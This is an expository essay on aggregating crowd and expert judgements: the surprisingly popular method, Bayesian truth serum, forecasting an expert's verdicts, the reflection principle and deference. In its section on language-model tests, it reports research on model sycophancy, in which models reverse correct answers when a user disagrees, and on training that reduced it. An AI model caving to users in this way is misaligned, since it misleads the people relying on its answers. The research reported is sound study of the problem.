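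Choosing the surprisingly popular answer can go seriously wrong when people misjudge how common a false belief is. Suppose 10% of people say the Moon landings were fake, while the average prediction is that 6% will. The surprisingly popular answer is then that the landings were fake, because more people give that answer than predicted. In the model, a minority larger than expected must have learned something true, but real minorities also pick up falsehoods, and outsiders may underestimate how far those have spread.

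The method can also fail when everybody's evidence is misleading, because it finds only the answer that the crowd's evidence best supports. Prelec and colleagues suggest wording questions accordingly, for example by asking what is more likely "given current evidence".

Questions with more than two answers need a more complicated rule, because several answers can get more votes than predicted. The researchers' version picks the answer whose supporters give the most probability to the true answer, which can be done without knowing which answer is true. It works only if the people who vote for an answer give that answer more probability than anyone else does. Suppose A is right, and one group gives 45% to A and 55% to B. They vote for B, although nobody else gives A more than 40%. The rule would then choose B, because B's supporters give A the most probability.

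### How much it improves on a majority vote

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions. Students judged statements about state capitals, online workers answered trivia questions, dermatologists decided from photographs whether skin lesions were malignant, and art professionals and graduate students estimated the prices of 90 artworks. Overall, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the questions where the researchers also measured confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24.2% fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

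These are reductions in errors, so the gain in accuracy can be modest. If a majority vote is right 86% of the time, removing 21.3% of its errors raises accuracy to about 89%.

How much the method helps also depends on the questions. It cut errors by 48% in the tests on state capitals, but every question there asked whether the state's largest city was its capital, the kind of question that misleads a majority. On trivia it cut errors by only 14%. For 81% of the trivia questions, people predicted a split between 40% and 60%, so the method could overturn only fairly close votes.

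The artworks show how a majority can be wrong even when individuals know something. People know that most paintings sell for less than $30,000, so they hesitate to call any one painting expensive. The average art professional had a 30% chance of placing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. Voting made the problem worse because it counted this shared knowledge once for every voter. The surprisingly popular method classified a work as expensive when only about 25% of people did, because people had predicted even fewer such votes.

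Results for sport have been weaker. In 2018, Lee and colleagues used the method to forecast National Football League games. They reported that it did slightly better than media experts when the participants were people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable. Lehmann notes that they later corrected this to slightly worse, and that a replication in 2020 had similar results. Football is a hard test because nobody knows the result in advance, whereas some people do know the answer to the Harrisburg question. If fans mostly read the same news and the better team often loses, there is little hidden knowledge for the method to find.

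### Paying for honest answers

Someone who wants a particular answer to win can cheat by predicting very few votes for it, which makes its real votes look surprising. A payment rule called Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, discourages this. A participant's score is

ln(actual share of their answer/average predicted share of their answer) + α × Σ actual share × ln(their predicted share/actual share),

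where the sum runs over all the possible answers and α is a positive number that sets the weight on predictions. The average is a geometric mean, which multiplies n predictions together and takes the nth root.

The sum is a logarithmic score for the participant's predictions. It is zero if they match the actual vote exactly and negative otherwise, so a false prediction costs the participant money. With α = 1, predicting a 70% yes vote when the actual vote is 65% lowers the score by 0.006, while predicting 90% lowers it by 0.23.

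The logarithm at the start of the formula rewards answers that are more common than predicted. If 65% answer yes and 35% answer no, but the average predictions are 75% and 25%, answering no earns ln(0.35/0.25) = 0.34 and answering yes earns ln(0.65/0.75) = −0.14. Participants don't know these results when they answer, but their own opinion is evidence about what others think. In the two-world example, people who vote yes expect a 78% yes vote and know that people who vote no will predict only 70%, so they think others are underestimating yes. People who vote no likewise think others are underestimating no. The table shows the average score that each group can expect from the answer if everyone else is honest.

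| Participant's real opinion | Expected score for saying yes | Expected score for saying no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, with 53% confidence | 0.01 | −0.26 |
| No, with 81% confidence | −0.09 | 0.14 |

Honesty is best in both rows, but the calculation depends on other people being honest too. Lehmann points out that participants could also settle on dishonest answers that pay at least as well.

It is also hard to test whether the formula itself makes people honest, because few participants could follow it. Researchers usually just tell them that honest answers earn the most. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method and notes that it would work equally well with no formula behind it. In one experiment, people who had to hand over the money gave away 44% of their earnings. People who answered hypothetically said they would give 77%, or 47% if they had been told that honest answers earned the most.

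Another experiment left out that claim and showed participants their scores as they went along. The survey asked which names they recognised, and some of the names were invented. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the survey progressed, which suggests that the scores themselves had some effect.

### Correcting for what everybody knows

The same kind of prediction can improve numerical estimates. In the earlier pandemic example, everyone had read a faulty report predicting 200,000 deaths, while the true figure was 320,000. If people give equal weight to the report and to private evidence that is right on average, their own estimates average 260,000. When they predict what others will say, they give the report more weight, and their predictions average 230,000.

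The gap between 260,000 and 230,000 shows that people's private evidence points to a higher figure than the report does. Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, describe a method that Palley and Soll published in 2019, which uses both kinds of answer to separate shared information from new information. Its simplest version moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by the size of the gap:

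260,000 + (260,000 − 230,000) = 290,000.

This removes half of the error. The full correction is the gap divided by the weight people give to their private evidence. That weight is one half here, so the corrected estimate is 260,000 + 30,000/0.5 = 320,000. An organiser rarely knows the weight, but it cannot be more than 1, so moving by the gap itself is the cautious choice.

Wilkening, Martinie and Howe (2022) used predictions to give more influence to people who know more. In their version of the surprisingly popular method, each person states a probability and predicts the average probability that others will state. The method chooses the answer whose average probability is higher than people predicted. Someone who says 90% and expects others to average 60% adds 30 points to the gap in that answer's favor, while someone who says 60% and expects 58% adds only 2. A person with unusual evidence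 therefore counts for more than someone who only repeats what everyone knows, but so does a person with an unusual delusion, as in the example of the Moon landings.

In *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, McCoy posed the problem of combining opinions on a single question without outside information about who is competent. McCoy and Prelec's 2024 model treats answers and predictions as noisy and estimates the right answer and people's expertise together. With several questions, it can use a person's answers to one as evidence about their answers to another.

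People can also explain their reasons. *Tell Me Why* proposes a scheme in which experts report to a supervisor one after another, each giving a probability and an explanation. The supervisor ignores any probability without an explanation. The organiser pays each expert according to how much their report improves the supervisor's forecast. If two experts cite the same study, the supervisor can count it once, which would be impossible with numbers alone. The scheme is theoretical, and the basic version needs a known outcome to settle the payments.

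A test on musical taste suggests that people's predictions of others' opinions are useful only when people may decline to answer. *Silence Routing* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) reanalysed data from 56 people to predict another person's taste. They had rated 24 pieces of music, estimated how much people in general would like each one, and said how hard it was to decide on their own rating. In simulations, the researchers replaced some ratings with the rater's estimate of general opinion, choosing the raters for whom the two differed most. This improved the predictions only if the researchers also left out people's responses to pieces they had found hard to judge.

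### Tests with language models

Language models are convenient for testing these methods because they can answer thousands of questions cheaply, but the surprisingly popular method has not helped much with them so far. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, four models judged 871 items of code review. The surprisingly popular rule and every variant of truth serum were about one percentage point less accurate than a simple majority vote. A smaller test on general-knowledge and science questions showed the same pattern. The truth-serum variants improved calibration, however, so they may still be useful for deciding how far to trust an answer.

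Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, offer a mathematical explanation. They estimated from many past answers how likely each model was to agree with each of the others, and used these estimates as the predictions instead of asking the models to predict one another. In their main mathematical model, the surprisingly popular method favours the right answer less strongly on average than a majority vote does.

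In one of their examples, four models answer a question with two options. Two are always right and two guess at random. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied two to two. The surprisingly popular method then chooses the wrong option, because it discounts predictable agreement and the reliable models always agree. It is right 75% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a majority vote that breaks ties at random.

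The theorem assumes, however, that every model is at least as good as chance and that the models make their mistakes independently. If independent models were all better than chance, the majority of a large enough group would almost always be right, so there would be no shared mistake like the Philadelphia one to correct. But language models do share mistakes. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Consensus is Not Verification* that polling models gave no consistent gain in accuracy on five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost of a single answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which appears to be another version of the same research, reports that models often agree on a wrong answer.

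Ai and colleagues propose reversing the correction by subtracting the votes that the models' opposite answers would have predicted. On real data sets, this beat a majority vote by about half a point to one point. On a set of hard questions where at least two of four strong models had chosen the same wrong answer, a majority vote was right only 17.2% of the time and the reversed method 18.7%. Another of their methods estimates each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement and weights its vote accordingly. It was right 24.8% of the time. For groups of language models, estimating who is reliable may therefore be more useful than looking for surprising answers.

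Truth serum has had more success as a way to train a single model. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to stop a model from abandoning its answer when a user disagrees. They sampled a group of responses to each true-or-false question. Every response contained an answer and a prediction of how the rest of the group would answer. They scored the responses with the truth-serum formula and trained the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones, without telling it which answers were correct. The share of answers the model reversed under pressure fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

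The predictions may not be essential to this result. The improvement disappeared when Mytsyk and colleagues dropped the prediction score from the formula, but a different scoring rule, which uses no predictions and rewards rarer answers more, also worked. They suspect that the extra reward for rare answers explains the improvement, though they tested only four rules on one data set. Their method also rewards a model for reporting what it already believes, so it cannot correct a false belief that the model holds consistently.

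### From a crowd to a single expert

The organisers of the experiment with Van Nostrand suggested applying a similar idea to one person. They would ask forecasters for their own beliefs as well as predictions of her verdict, and give more weight to those who predicted her accurately and still disagreed.

Disagreement from someone who predicted a verdict may be more informative than disagreement from someone who didn't. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance that a water filter works at 20%, and an epidemiologist puts it at 70%. One forecaster predicted that the epidemiologist would say 65%, and the other predicted 25%. The forecaster who predicted 25% may have missed the evidence that persuaded the epidemiologist. The one who predicted 65% expected the verdict but rejected it because the largest trial relied on parents' memories. If the epidemiologist overlooked that problem, this forecaster's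 disagreement is worth knowing about.

But people can predict an expert's verdicts perfectly and still be wrong about the subject. Someone who believes that the Earth is 6,000 years old can easily predict what a geologist will say about its age. An accurate prediction is evidence of understanding only if the verdict was hard to predict. An organiser should therefore judge forecasters by how far they beat the aggregate, especially on verdicts that surprised most people. Even forecasters who do well by this measure may understand the expert's habits better than they understand the subject. For example, a lawyer may be able to predict a judge's rulings on patents without understanding the inventions.

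The theorem about crowds doesn't resolve this, because a single expert's vote is always unanimous. If the epidemiologist accepts a claim, the share of experts accepting it is 100%, which is more than anyone predicted unless they were certain. If the epidemiologist rejects it, rejection is the surprisingly popular answer for the same reason. Applied to one person, the rule always selects the expert's answer, and the disagreement it was supposed to use has no effect.

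A single verdict is also much weaker evidence than the vote of a large crowd. If an expert accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, an acceptance doubles the odds that a claim is true. This raises a 10% chance of being true to 18%, however surprising the acceptance was. In the crowd model, we can identify the actual world from thousands of votes, so the starting probability no longer matters.

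The theorem also relies on people predicting others who reason as they do. A forecaster's private doubt about the filter may not be evidence about what the epidemiologist will conclude. If the epidemiologist trusts every large trial, the verdict will be the same whether or not the filter works, so comparing it with the predictions will reveal nothing about the filter. An organiser could instead apply the theorem to the forecasters, by asking each one whether the claim is true and what the other forecasters will say. That would need a large group and would leave out the expert.

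In a different kind of theory, a forecaster's disagreement can help improve on one expert. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, study how to combine calibrated forecasters so that the result is at least as informative as a chosen expert. One of their examples can be described with three equally common types of patient. The expert cannot tell types A and B apart and gives both a 30% chance of having a disease, but gives type C 70%. A forecaster gives type A 10% but cannot tell B from C, and gives both 60%. The expert's 30% must be the average for A and B, so B's chance must be 50%, since A's is 10%.

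| Patient | Expert | Forecaster | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Type B | 30% | 60% | 50% |
| Type C | 70% | 60% | 70% |

The forecaster disagrees with the expert about all three types. He or she is right about A, wrong about C and closer than the expert about B. The combination is exact because both people are perfectly calibrated and the organiser knows which types each of them groups together. An organiser would need many past cases to learn this, and a scheme that asks one expert about varied historical claims won't have that many.

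### What would test the idea

A direct test needs claims whose answers the organiser knows but the expert and the forecasters do not. For each claim, the organiser would record the forecaster's own probability that the claim is true, the forecaster's prediction of the verdict, the verdict and the truth. The claims could come from published experiments that other scientists have since tried to replicate. The expert would judge from the original paper whether the result was likely to replicate.

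People disagree more about hard claims, so the expert might be wrong more often when anyone disagrees, not only when a good predictor does. The organiser must therefore compare the claims disputed by good predictors of the expert with those disputed by poor ones. Suppose the expert is right about 75% of the claims that poor predictors dispute, but only 60% of those that good predictors dispute. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would take about 150 disputed claims from each group. If each group disputes a different fifth of the claims, the organiser needs about 750 claims, which would take an expert more than 560 hours at 45 minutes per verdict.

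Nobody seems to have published such a test. The experiment with Van Nostrand did not collect forecasters' own beliefs separately. The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity comes closer, because researchers could check whether superforecasters who accurately predicted the AI specialists' median, but disagreed with it, did better on the few questions that have since resolved. This would test disagreement with a panel rather than with a person.

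A forecaster who is paid only for predicting the verdict has no reason to think hard about their own belief, and may repeat the prediction or invent a bold disagreement to look perceptive. In the test, the organiser can score forecasters' own beliefs against the truth. In ordinary use, where the truth is unknown, the organiser could pay a bonus for a disagreement that leads the expert to revise a verdict, though this would also reward arguments that are persuasive but wrong.

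A less demanding experiment could measure how much the expert revises each verdict after reading one written objection. The objection would come from either a good or a poor predictor, and the organiser wouldn't tell the expert which. If objections from good predictors led to larger revisions, they would probably contain more that the expert had missed. If revisions vary by 10 points, detecting an average difference of 5 points would take about 63 objections of each kind. Reading all 126 at ten minutes each would take the expert 21 hours, in addition to the time spent on the original verdicts.

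## When is a good forecast of an expert also a good forecast of the truth?

Someone deciding whether to buy water filters wants to know if the filters work, and will probably read a predicted verdict of 65% as a 65% chance that they do. Whether this is reasonable depends on how the expert goes wrong. We can write any verdict as

verdict = truth + bias + noise.

A verdict is often a probability, so "truth" here means the probability that a faultless reading of all the available evidence would support. Bias is the average error the expert would make if they could judge the same claim many times, starting fresh each time. An epidemiologist who trusts large trials too much has a bias. Noise is the variation between those attempts, which might arise because different papers came up first in a search.

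If the penalty is the squared distance between the report and the expert's verdict, a forecaster does best by reporting the expected verdict. Any other report raises the expected penalty by the square of its distance from the expected verdict. The noise in the verdict averages out to zero, so the best report is the forecaster's estimate of the truth plus their estimate of the expert's bias.

Suppose a forecaster believes a claim is 70% likely to be true and expects the expert to say 50%. Reporting 0.70 instead of 0.50 adds (0.70 − 0.50)² = 0.04 to the expected penalty. Over 25 such questions, the added penalty would equal the penalty for one completely certain forecast that turned out wrong. A forecaster who wants to win will therefore report 0.50.

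Forecasters can pass on an expert's biases only if they know about them. A newcomer who thinks the expert is unbiased will report 0.70, and will keep losing until they learn from the audits that the expert is hard to convince. An organiser who uses audits to correct the unaudited forecasts can introduce the same bias. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, the forecasts were 0.05 above the verdicts on average, so the organiser lowered them all by 0.05. If the forecasts had been right on average and the expert too sceptical, this correction would have made the forecasts less accurate about the claims themselves.

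### When the forecast is more accurate than the verdict

A forecast can still be closer to the truth than the verdict it predicts, because it leaves out the expert's noise. If the errors are unrelated, the verdict has a mean squared error of bias² + noise², where noise is the standard deviation of the expert's random error. A forecaster who knows the bias exactly has a mean squared error of bias² + (own error about the truth)². Both include the same bias term, so the forecast is more accurate whenever the forecaster's typical error about the truth is smaller than the expert's noise.

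| Typical error, in percentage points | Hasty expert | Thorough expert |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 10 | 10 |
| Noise | 15 | 5 |
| Verdict, compared with the truth | 18.0 | 11.2 |
| Forecast of the verdict, compared with the truth | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Forecaster's own belief, compared with the truth | 12.0 | 12.0 |

The forecast is more accurate than the hasty expert's verdict but less accurate than the thorough expert's. Goldberg's formulas could diagnose patients better than the psychologists they imitated because the psychologists' judgments were noisy. Averaging many forecasts also reduces their error about the truth, though less if the forecasters all rely on the same sources. But with either expert, the forecasters' own beliefs are more accurate than the forecasts the organiser pays them for.

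Asking an expert the same question twice measures their noise but not their bias, because a biased expert will make the same mistake both times. Measuring bias requires claims whose truth is known. If the expert's verdicts are around 70% and each claim is either true or false, the gap between verdict and outcome has a standard deviation of about 46 percentage points. The organiser would need about 84 such claims to estimate the average bias with a standard error of 5 points.

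### Predicting which way the expert will move

A forecaster who expects the verdict to differ from the expert's present opinion claims to know which way the expert will move. According to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which dates from 1984, rational people cannot know this about themselves. The principle requires that

present probability of A, given that my later probability of A will be r = r.

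If someone learned that they would be 80% sure of rain tomorrow evening, they should be 80% sure now. The rule from the water-filter example, that the present belief equals the average of the possible later ones, follows directly:

P(A) = Σ P(later belief is r) × P(A, given that later belief is r) = Σ P(later belief is r) × r.

Mathematicians call a sequence of numbers with this property a martingale.

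*Reflections on reflection* (1994) recounts how van Fraassen defended the principle with a "Dutch book", a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose someone gives A a 50% chance today but is certain to give it 80% tomorrow. Today they will accept $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if A is true. Tomorrow they will buy it back for $0.80, losing $0.30 whether or not A is true.

The principle concerns only what people can foresee from their own information, so an outsider with different information can often do better. Suppose an expert gives a claim a 40% chance and is about to read a study that reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time. A favourable study will raise the expert's probability to 73%, and an unfavourable one will lower it to 14%. The expert gives a favourable result a 44% chance and so expects, on average, to stay at 40%. But a forecaster who has seen other evidence and puts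 the claim at 70% gives a favourable result a 62% chance. This forecaster expects the expert to end, on average, at

0.62 × 73% + 0.38 × 14% ≈ 50%.

This could be the same forecaster who believed the claim was 70% likely to be true and predicted a verdict of 50%. The expert here has no bad habits and only lacks some of the evidence. If the expert read five independent studies of this quality, the forecaster would expect a verdict of about 64%. So when an expert handles evidence well, more research brings the best forecast of the verdict closer to the forecaster's own belief.

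### Testing an expert's changes of mind

If people can predict an expert's revisions from the expert's own earlier answers, the expert is mishandling evidence. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test for this that works even when nobody knows what the right beliefs were. When a probability changes from p to p′, they measure the movement as (p′ − p)² and the uncertainty before the change as p(1 − p). The movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to

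(2p − 1)(p − p′),

which averages zero if p is the average of the possible later beliefs. Over many revisions, a rational person's total movement should therefore roughly equal the total fall in uncertainty.

One of their examples is a person who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads, starting at 25%. If the first coin lands heads, the estimate rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate falls to 0%, for a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty at the start, 0.25 × 0.75.

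Too much movement means beliefs tend to drift back towards 50%. Suppose the verdicts average 70% whenever an expert's first impression is 80%. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can then beat the first impression by predicting 70%. Sometimes a single question can raise suspicion. Someone who starts at 50% and then swings six times between 20% and 80% has a total movement above 2.07, which would happen to a rational person at most 5% of the time.

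Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events and could revise their probabilities as often as they liked. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Among people who made more forecasts than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. The volunteers were paid for taking part, not for accuracy, which may have made them careless. Prices for sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair moved less than 5% too much, and about 1% too much excluding the smallest trades.

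A calibration test can miss people who forget everything except the latest piece of evidence, because they can be perfectly calibrated and yet keep changing their minds without becoming any more certain. The movement test is poor at detecting a wrong starting point. In simulations, it almost never detected people who reasoned correctly but started at 60% when they should have started at 50%.

An organiser could run the test on an expert's quick answers and later verdicts. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only when the squared changes in probability add up to at least 3. If a typical revision is 20 percentage points, reaching 3 takes 75 questions, so Van Nostrand's eight claims are far too few.

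When experts give a whole curve, as Van Nostrand did, the average squared shift in its centre should equal the average fall in its variance. So if a curve has a standard deviation of 5 points, its centre should typically move by no more than 5 points, and repeated shifts of 15 points would show that the first curves were too narrow.

A failed test doesn't show whether the expert's verdict is better than their first impression. If first impressions are too extreme and research corrects them, the verdict is better, and a good forecast of the verdict is too. But the verdict may be worse if the expert overreacts to whichever paper they read last.

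### Adopting an expert's probabilities

Philosophers have asked what has to be true of an expert before other people should adopt the expert's probabilities. The strictest answer uses a definition from the logician Haim Gaifman. A set of probabilities is an expert function for someone if, for every claim H,

their probability of H, given that the expert's probability of H is x = x.

The reflection principle thus tells people to treat their later selves as expert functions.

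Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, points out that this means deferring both to the expert's information and to their judgment, which is how they reason from that information. A weather forecaster who has all the data but is drunk fails on judgment. One who doesn't know that somebody has been secretly seeding the clouds fails only on information. If that forecaster gives rain a 5% chance, the cloud-seeder should not adopt the 5%, but should adopt the probability the forecaster would give after hearing about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom people treat this way a guru:

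P(H, given that the adviser has probabilities P′) = P′(H, given X),

where X is whatever the person knows and the adviser does not.

An organiser could use this distinction by asking forecasters what the expert would conclude if told a particular fact. In the water-filter example, the question could be what the epidemiologist would conclude if told that the largest trial relied on parents' memories. If the forecaster expects the verdict to fall from 65% to 25%, the two mainly have different information, and a short note would settle most of the disagreement. If the forecaster still expects 65%, they disagree about how to weigh the trial.

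### Objections to reflection

The best-known objection to the reflection principle is that people can foresee their own bad judgment. In an example from the philosopher David Christensen, Bob expects that at midnight he will be drunk and confident that he can drive perfectly. He shouldn't believe now that he will be fit to drive. A friend could predict Bob's midnight opinion exactly and learn nothing about his driving. Other critics used the example of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would impair his judgment. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to such cases by generalising the principle and arguing for it without Dutch books.

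One way to keep the principle is to limit which changes of belief it covers. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes the original principle as being about learning, or favourable changes in belief generally, and drinking is neither. But someone still has to decide which changes are favourable, which is hard, and with a real expert that is usually what people disagree about.

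Forgetting raises a different objection to deferring to one's later self. Joe remembers having sushi for breakfast today and has no reason to doubt it, but in a year he will have no idea what he ate. Elga replies that Joe should treat his later self as a guru and ask what that self would believe if given Joe's present memories.

Losing track of time causes a similar problem. Suppose a traveller without a watch thinks there is a 50% chance that a train will ever come, and knows that if it comes, it will come in exactly an hour. After 55 minutes, the traveller will wonder whether the hour has already passed, and will become less confident that the train is coming, perhaps 40%. The traveller can foresee this drop from the start, but it is no reason to be less confident now. Elga solves this by asking what the traveller would believe later if told the exact time.

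Neither reply helps Bob, whose judgment will be impaired however much he knows. Elga considers how much weight to give the opinions of advisers with imperfect judgment. He argues that people should give the opinion of someone they consider an equally good judge the same weight as their own.

Suppose two friends who think they are equally good at judging horse races disagree about which horse won. If one of them stays 70% confident of being right, that friend must think the other is probably wrong. After enough disagreements like this, the confident friend could conclude that they are the better judge without ever checking a result. Elga considers this absurd and argues that the friends should give both opinions equal weight. The usual objection is that his view would make people suspend judgment on nearly every controversial question.

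This argument also applies to forecasters who disagree with the verdict they predict. A forecaster who considers the epidemiologist an equally good judge of the filter, and is confident that the verdict will be 65%, shouldn't wait for it before moving away from their own estimate of 20%. Keeping both numbers is consistent only if the forecaster has a reason, other than the disagreement itself, to trust this particular verdict less, such as the epidemiologist's record of believing large trials that turned out to be wrong.

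### Trusting an overconfident expert

Hardly anyone satisfies Gaifman's condition. As Elga notes, people rightly follow a weather forecaster who predicts snow, but would stop if the forecaster predicted a rain of eggplants. Some experts also doubt their own expertise, a problem that the philosopher David Lewis noted in 1980 and that Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues discuss in *Deference Done Better* (2021). Suppose people want to defer to the best-informed person in a room, who isn't sure of being the best informed. Anyone who learns what that person thinks, and that they are the best informed, becomes certain of something the person doubts, and so can't adopt all of that person's opinions.

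Dorst and colleagues propose a weaker condition. People should defer to an expert if, whatever decision they face, they would rather have it made with the expert's probabilities than with their own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call total trust. For any quantity and any threshold t,

own estimate, given that the expert's estimate is at least t ≥ t.

The same holds in reverse for estimates of at most t. This condition is also equivalent to expecting the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure.

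The idea is related to a theorem the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Good proved that someone who responds rationally to free information never expects to do worse by looking at it before deciding. The trusted expert in this case is that same person after seeing the information.

The conditions give different answers for an expert who is informed but overconfident. In an example equivalent to one in *Deference Done Better*, a client gives a claim a 50% chance of being true. The expert will say 100% a quarter of the time and 0% a quarter of the time, and will be right in both cases. The other half of the time, the expert will say 60%, although the claim is true in only half of those cases.

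The expert fails Gaifman's condition because the client should assign the claim a probability of 50% when the expert says 60%. The martingale rule also fails, since the client expects the expert's verdict to average 55%. But the expert satisfies total trust, because the claim is true two thirds of the time when the expert says at least 60% and one third of the time when the expert says at most 60%.

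Suppose the client can pay $0.55 for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true. A client who decides alone declines the ticket and earns nothing. An expert who decides for the client buys the ticket after concluding 60% or 100%, for an average profit of about 9 cents. The client does best by hearing the expert's verdict, correcting the 60% to 50% and then deciding, for an average profit of about 11 cents. *Local Trust* likewise concludes from a similar example that a person can prefer an expert's probabilities to their own and still improve on them.

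Total trust allows only limited overconfidence. If this expert said 70% instead of 60% in the uncertain cases, the claim would be true only 67% of the time when the expert said 70% or more, so the expert would not qualify for total trust. A more familiar overconfident expert says 95% half the time and 5% the other half, when the right figures are 80% and 20%. This expert doesn't qualify either, and would buy tickets at $0.90 that are worth only $0.80 on average.

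| | Client's own 50% | Expert who says 60% for 50% | Expert who says 95% for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets Gaifman's condition | – | No | No |
| Passes total trust | – | Yes | No |
| Brier score if the client adopts the verdicts | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Brier score if the client corrects them first | – | 0.125 | 0.16 |

Even the more overconfident expert gets a better Brier score than the client. An organiser who compared only Brier scores might therefore let this expert decide everything, even though the client would then lose money on some bets. Dorst and colleagues point out that, in general, a better expected Brier score is not enough to justify deference. An expert who fails total trust can still be useful, because by Good's theorem a client who treats the verdict as evidence, instead of adopting it, can only expect to gain.

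Forecasts of an overconfident expert are less overconfident than the verdicts. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that this expert will say 95% and a 30% chance of 5%. The best forecast is

0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 5% = 68%,

while the chance that the claim is true is 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 20% = 62%. The forecast is 6 points too high, compared with 15 for a verdict of 95%. It is also less informative, because the forecaster doesn't know what the expert will find. An organiser who had learned from questions with known answers that this expert's 95% means 80%, and that 5% means 20%, could convert the 68% back into 62%.

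## Does predicting experts train calibration or deference?

Someone who spends a year predicting an epidemiologist's verdicts will probably get better at it. They may also become a better judge of health claims, or they may just start to think like the epidemiologist.

Practice at predicting an expert's verdicts could improve three abilities: calibration about those verdicts, calibration about whether the claims are true, and independent reasoning, which includes noticing evidence the expert would overlook. A forecaster can easily become calibrated about the verdicts without improving the other two abilities. If the expert is an epidemiologist who accepts nearly every claim backed by a trial of more than 1,000 people, the forecaster can predict the verdicts by checking only the size of the trial.

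### An experiment that could tell them apart

An organiser could randomly divide forecasters into three groups and give them all the same 200 claims, which the expert has already judged. The claims could again be about whether published experiments replicate, so that the answers are known. After each forecast, one group would learn the expert's verdict and another would learn the answer. The third would get no feedback, because people may improve just by practising.

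Everyone would then see 100 new claims with known answers, half of them from a subject not covered in training. For each claim, they would give their own probability that it is true and predict the expert's verdict. Suppose the expert is wrong about 30 of the 100. If practice on verdicts teaches deference, the group that trained on verdicts should do worse on those 30 than the group that trained on answers, because its members' own beliefs will lean towards the expert's mistakes. On the other 70 claims, it may do just as well or better. The organiser needs both results, because someone who always contradicts the expert would do very well on the 30.

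Detecting independent reasoning requires a further test, because a forecaster can also reach the right answer by trusting the right person. The organiser could write two versions of some study descriptions, one with a flaw that the expert habitually overlooks, and give each forecaster one version at random. Forecasters who reason for themselves should give a lower probability when the flaw is there, while those who have absorbed the expert's habits won't react to it.

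The experiment would not need to be very large. If forecasters' average Brier scores on the 30 claims have a standard deviation of 0.08, about 112 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03. No one seems to have run the experiment yet, so the evidence has to come from related research.

### The case for useful training

An expert's verdicts can give forecasters feedback within days on questions that would otherwise give none for years, if ever.

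Forecasters can also learn faster from verdicts than from outcomes, because verdicts are less noisy. Suppose a forecaster is trying to learn how often claims of a certain kind are true, and the answer is 70%. Because each outcome is only a yes or a no, it takes about 84 of them to estimate this rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. If an expert's verdicts on such claims vary by 10 points around their average, four verdicts are enough. But if the expert's average is 10 points too high, the forecaster will learn 80% instead of 70%, and more verdicts won't help. The standard error from outcomes falls to 10 points after about 21 of them, and beyond that they give a better estimate than any number of verdicts. A forecaster who will see that many outcomes soon should therefore learn from them, but may reasonably rely on the expert if none will arrive for a decade.

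People can learn some calibration quickly. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* describes a tournament in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of generic training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The training was not about football, so the benefit carried over to a new subject. But the study was exploratory and relied on matching similar students after the fact.

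Other results on transfer are less encouraging. In a petroleum engineering experiment, feedback improved participants' calibration on general questions but helped little with technical ones, apparently because they did not recognise that the same skill applied. We therefore shouldn't assume that calibration carries over from predicting an expert's verdicts to judging whether claims are true. Some general caution probably does carry over. Forecasters who assign verdicts a 90% probability but are right about only 70% of them learn that they are overconfident, and they may remember this when they judge the claims themselves.

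Forecasters may learn more from the expert's reasons than from their scores. If the epidemiologist explains that a trial is weak because a third of the families dropped out, forecasters can look for the same weakness in the next trial. But knowing more about a subject does not by itself make people better calibrated. Psychologists found that teaching people about a judgment task, instead of giving them feedback on their accuracy, made them more overconfident. The expert's explanations are therefore likely to work best alongside scores.

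### The case for deference

Forecasters paid to predict an expert's verdicts earn more by reproducing the expert's bias and leaving out their own doubts. After enough practice, they may stop having those doubts.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) provides some of the best evidence that an adviser's bias can outlast the advice. In the study, 169 students classified 60 images of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy, based on whether dark or light cells were more common. Half of the students saw recommendations from what they took to be an AI system. The recommendations were right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. Students who saw the recommendations misclassified 2.2 of those ten samples on average, compared with 0.7 for students who worked alone. Error counts varied widely, so a minority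 of students probably made most of the mistakes.

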